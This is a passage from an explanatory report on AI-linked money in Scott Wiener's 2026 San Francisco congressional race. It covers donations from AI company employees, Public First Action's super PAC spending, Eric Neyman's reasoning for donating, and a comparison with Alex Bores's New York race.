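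The best local evidence of whether voters cared comes from the campaigns' canvassers. Before September, they might have heard only general questions about where their candidate stood on AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, caused widespread alarm by warning publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Two weeks later, the campaigns were preparing canvassers for more specific conversations, according to *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026). This suggests that interest had grown, but nobody counted the questions, and people who stop to talk to a canvasser tend to follow politics more closely than most.

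The candidates also spent a good deal of both October debates on AI. Miller called it a central issue in the first, which also covered housing and foreign policy. The debates show that journalists and candidates thought AI was worth arguing about, but they are weaker evidence that voters cared.

Both finalists promised to regulate AI, so even voters who cared a great deal about it had no obvious choice in November. They had to weigh Wiener's experience against Chan's distance from the industry. The candidates differed more clearly on the data centre moratorium, and Wiener won despite taking what looks like the less popular side. Many people who would fight a data centre in their own neighbourhood may not want to stop construction across the country, and San Franciscans may have cared more about other issues.

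## Who in AI paid to help Wiener, and what did they want?

Most of the AI money supporting Wiener came from people and groups who said they wanted stricter regulation. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave his campaign about $312,000 by June 2026. Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, the super PAC that supported him. Leading the Future, a rival super PAC network that favours lighter, nationally uniform AI rules, appears to have spent nothing on the race. Chakrabarti's claim that AI donors rewarded Wiener for weakening SB 53 does not fit well with who gave and when, though Public First Action keeps most of its donors secret.

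### The case for giving

On the day Wiener entered the race, Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, urged people worried about AI to donate to him. Two days earlier, Neyman had made the same case for Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Neyman gave Wiener $7,000, the most an individual may give a candidate ($3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for November).

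Pelosi had not yet announced her retirement, and Neyman put the chance that she would retire at 60%. He gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she retired and 10% if she ran again. These estimates imply an overall chance of about 31% (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.10). Neyman said that he had very little information about Pelosi's plans and that his advice depended heavily on the 60% figure.

Neyman estimated that a dollar given to Wiener that day would do 75% as much good as a dollar given to Bores on his first day. Most of this, 58 percentage points, came from helping Wiener win. Neyman put the chance that Pelosi would retire at 60%. He assumed that a donation would improve Wiener's chances 90% as much as it would have improved Bores's if she retired, but only 30% as much if she stayed. He also thought electing Wiener would be worth 87.5% as much as electing Bores, which gives 0.875 × (0.60 ×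 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30) ≈ 0.58. Another 6 points came from the chance that strong fundraising would nudge Pelosi towards retiring, and the last 11 from closer ties between Wiener and AI safety advocates.

Neyman ranked Bores higher mainly because Pelosi had not yet announced her retirement. If she had, he would have rated the two donations almost equally. He was also confident that Bores would make AI a top priority, but guessed that Wiener would start with housing and economic growth. He expected this to change if AI became a prominent public issue, and thought Wiener might then become the leading expert on AI safety in Congress. Neyman later acknowledged that he had left out one drawback of a Wiener victory, which was that Wiener would leave the state Senate two years before term limits forced him out.

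He was open about wanting influence as well as a victory for Wiener. He asked donors to use a special link so that the campaign would know they cared about AI safety, and he hoped other politicians would notice the money too.

### Employees of AI companies

Pho and Waldron (2026) examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for Mission Local's *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*. They found that 34 Anthropic employees gave Wiener's campaign about $200,000 in total, 17 OpenAI employees gave $93,000 and four Google DeepMind employees gave about $19,000. The average donor gave between $5,000 and $6,000, so many must have given close to the maximum. Their gifts were a small part of his fundraising. The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network’s Choice*, which criticized his reliance on technology money, reported that his campaign had raised $5.7 million by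 late October.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who publicly resigned from DeepMind in July over its contract with the Pentagon, gave at least half of the DeepMind total. He told Mission Local that he donated because he was worried that no US law required AI companies to notify the federal government of cybersecurity incidents. Wiener's platform included federal incident reporting.

The OpenAI employees were at odds with some of their executives. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main funders of Leading the Future. The company said that employees who donate speak for themselves. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave Wiener $3,000, according to 48 Hills's *Wiener claims right-wing dark money is out to prevent him from winning* (2026). That is too little to reveal much about what Altman wanted.

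### Public First Action's $3.5 million

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in 2025. It campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, and has three affiliated super PACs, according to Axios's *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. In San Francisco, however, it gave its money to Abundant Future, an existing local group.

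Abundant Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows a first payment of $500,000 on 13 April 2026. On 13 October, three weeks before the election, Zhou's *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (2026) relayed a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl News that Public First Action had put in another $3 million. Together, the payments match the $3.5 million listed in the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI. Transformer leaves this money out of its California total because it was indirect. The $3.5 million exceeds all the direct AI-linked spending that the tracker lists in the state, about $2 million.

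Public First Action's April payment helped keep Abundant Future's spring campaign going. Abundant Future had $333,000 at the start of the month and spent $480,000 by 13 May. More than two-thirds of the money it raised in those six weeks came from Public First Action. Abundant Future was then running advertisements and sending mailers that portrayed Chakrabarti as an outsider. The postcard about his Maryland house had gone out in March, before Public First Action gave anything.

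After the primary, Abundant Future began spending on Wiener's contest with Chan. In late August it paid $126,054 for a mailing that named Wiener, bringing its reported spending on the November election to $178,054. It spent much more later. The *Abundant Future* page of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance, lists $3.3 million in independent expenditures, compared with less than $500,000 in the first four and a half months of 2026. The group had raised $4.9 million in all. If that includes the October payment, as the size of the total suggests, Public First Action provided about 70% of it.

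Voters could easily have missed Abundant Future's connection to AI. The group did not mention AI on its donation page, where it described its aim as leadership for San Francisco that would defend "our people, our values, and the Constitution".

### What "Anthropic-backed" means

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It said both donations were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". A Public First Action spokesman confirmed the restriction on the first gift, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

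The label "Anthropic-backed" is therefore accurate for Public First Action, but it does not show that Anthropic paid for advertising in San Francisco. If the group kept to the restriction, the $3.5 million came from other donors. They had given enough to cover it, since the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. Even so, if Anthropic's gift pays for public education that the group would have funded anyway, the group can spend more of its other money on candidates.

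Public First Action does not have to name its donors and generally does not. Carson told CNBC that its donors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but he did not say who paid for the group's support for Wiener.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money in May to Public First, a super PAC in the same network. The group can spend on candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), but Transformer's page on Public First lists no independent expenditures by it. Public First passed most of its money to the network's Democratic super PAC, and Transformer lists no spending by that PAC on Wiener.

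### Technology donors with other interests

Abundant Future registered with the FEC on 3 October 2025, and its first donors were wealthy local technology figures. They included Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple; Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator; the investor Jeremy Liew; and Jeremy Stoppelman, the chief executive of Yelp. Mission Local reported in April that all four backed Wiener and had spent heavily against progressives in San Francisco.

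Larsen and Tan had strong reasons to support Wiener besides AI. Both liked his housing bills and opposed two proposed taxes, a one-off state tax on billionaires and a city tax on companies with highly paid chief executives. Larsen had given $100,000 to Abundant Future, but he and Ripple had put more than $12 million into fighting the billionaire tax, according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026). Wiener came out against both taxes in the spring. The Intercept quoted Jeremy Mack, who runs the Phoenix Project, as saying that supporting them would have been "political suicide" for Wiener, given his donors. Wiener said he did not want to disrupt the mayor's economic recovery plans and that the state already relied too much on income taxes from the wealthy.

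These donors disagreed about AI. Tan had been angry about one of Wiener's AI bills but still gave Abundant Future $25,000. Larsen said he supported candidates who wanted AI regulation, and planned to spend millions on Bores. Other supporters had nothing to do with AI. Smart Justice California, a criminal justice reform group, was Abundant Future's largest donor in early 2026, with $250,000. J Street Action Fund, which favours a two-state solution for Israel and the Palestinians, announced a $60,000 advertising campaign for Wiener.

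A second super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, worked closely with Wiener's campaign on canvassing. This would have been illegal before 2024, when the FEC began letting campaigns and super PACs plan and pay for canvassing together, though they are still barred from coordinating advertising. By the end of March the group had raised more than $500,000 and spent more than $260,000 supporting Wiener, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener's super PAC is a dark-money mess*. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, told Gazetteer SF that such arrangements made candidates accountable to "big money and special interests" instead of their constituents.

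In August, 48 Hills's *‘Independent’ super PAC paying Wiener campaign staffers, records show* reported that the super PAC had spent more than $677,000 on Wiener and identified five people whom both the super PAC and the campaign had paid. Jim Sutton, an election lawyer, told 48 Hills that the overlap raised the possibility of illegal coordination if staff passed inside information between the two. Neither responded to the outlet. The arrangement let large donors pay for much of Wiener's fieldwork, but the dispute was about campaign finance law, not AI policy.

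### Chakrabarti's and Chan's money

Chakrabarti spent $10 million of his own technology fortune, nearly three times what Public First Action gave to Abundant Future. When he complained at a debate that cryptocurrency billionaires and venture capitalists were paying for attacks on him, Wiener replied that Chakrabarti had spent more of his own technology money than everyone else combined, KQED reported. Chakrabarti did not depend on donors who might want something from him, but most candidates could not afford to campaign that way. After losing, he spent another $1.4 million over the summer on Chan and candidates elsewhere, according to Gazetteer SF's *Saikat Chakrabarti is still pumping money into SF’s left* (2026).

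Chan had raised only $459,000 by the end of March. Local unions were the main funders of a super PAC supporting her. Four days before the primary, Mission Local (2026) reported that two other groups, which it called "mysterious", had spent $435,000 to support her. Her fundraising then improved with Pelosi's help. *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026) reports that she raised more than Wiener from July to September. He had raised $3 million more over the whole campaign, but by mid-October they had the same amount left to spend. The $3 million from Public First Action arrived just as Chan had caught up with Wiener in cash.

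### Why New York was different

Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 from donors including Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity, so it could easily have afforded to oppose Wiener. But Transformer lists no spending in CA-11 by the super PACs it labels "pro-innovation", the side Leading the Future represents. In two other California districts, it lists spending by such PACs of $599,280 for the Democrat Jimmy Panetta and $400,130 for the Republican Jay Obernolte.

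In New York, Leading the Future made Bores its main target. CNBC reported that it spent about $8 million opposing him, largely because he had pushed for a tougher RAISE Act than the version the governor signed. Public First Action's network spent more than that to help him, as the table shows.

| | Wiener | Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' gifts to the campaign | About $200,000 | $254,000 |
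| OpenAI employees' gifts to the campaign | $93,000 | $86,000 |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | $3.5 million, through Abundant Future | $15 million, through its Democratic super PAC |
| Leading the Future | No recorded spending | About $8 million against |
| Result | Won in November | Lost the June primary |

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, but this was not a clear victory for the industry, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that advocates AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Given his group's position, Calvin had reason to see the attack as a failure.

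Leading the Future may have stayed out of San Francisco because it had no better candidate to support. Both of Wiener's main rivals supported the data centre moratorium that he opposed. Wiener was also the favourite throughout, and an attack might have helped him by giving him a well-funded industry opponent to run against.

### Was the money a reward?

Chakrabarti made his accusation on 20 April 2026, a week after Public First Action's first payment. Abundant Future first disclosed that payment in a filing on 21 May, so it is unclear whether he knew about it. The payment came after SB 53 became law, as a reward would. But it also came seven months after the legislature weakened the bill, and Wiener's election campaign is a simpler explanation for the timing. Most of Public First Action's money, the other $3 million, came later, about five months after Wiener published a platform considerably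 stricter than SB 53.

The group's stated aims also count against the claim. Carson said its fundraising sent the message that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". The group spent over four times as much on Bores, who had pushed for a tougher law than the one New York adopted. Leading the Future would have been a more likely source of money for weakening a bill. It endorsed the RAISE Act after the governor reduced the reporting duties and penalties and brought the law closer to California's, but appears to have given Wiener no help.

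Neyman wanted to reward Wiener for fighting for SB 1047. He argued that politicians would be less willing to take on such hard fights if people who cared about the issue did not support them afterwards. He liked SB 53 but thought it did not go far enough.

Anthropic's position is harder to interpret because it both advocates regulation and is subject to it. Critics suggest that it promotes policies that would benefit its business, according to *Public First*, Citation Needed's guide to the network's funding. Anthropic had supported SB 53, which mostly required what it was already doing. But when it announced its second donation, it said that transparency was no longer enough and called for independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties and, eventually, government power to block the release of such models. These measures would restrict Anthropic too, though they might burden smaller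 competitors more.

Public First Action's undisclosed donors could still have had a private motive. But there is better evidence that donors hoped to influence what Wiener would do in Congress than that they were rewarding him for SB 53. At the October debate, Chan asked whether voters could trust Wiener to regulate AI. The answer depends partly on which donors he listens to. Neyman and Turner wanted tougher rules for AI companies, while Tan had objected to one of Wiener's earlier attempts to write such rules.
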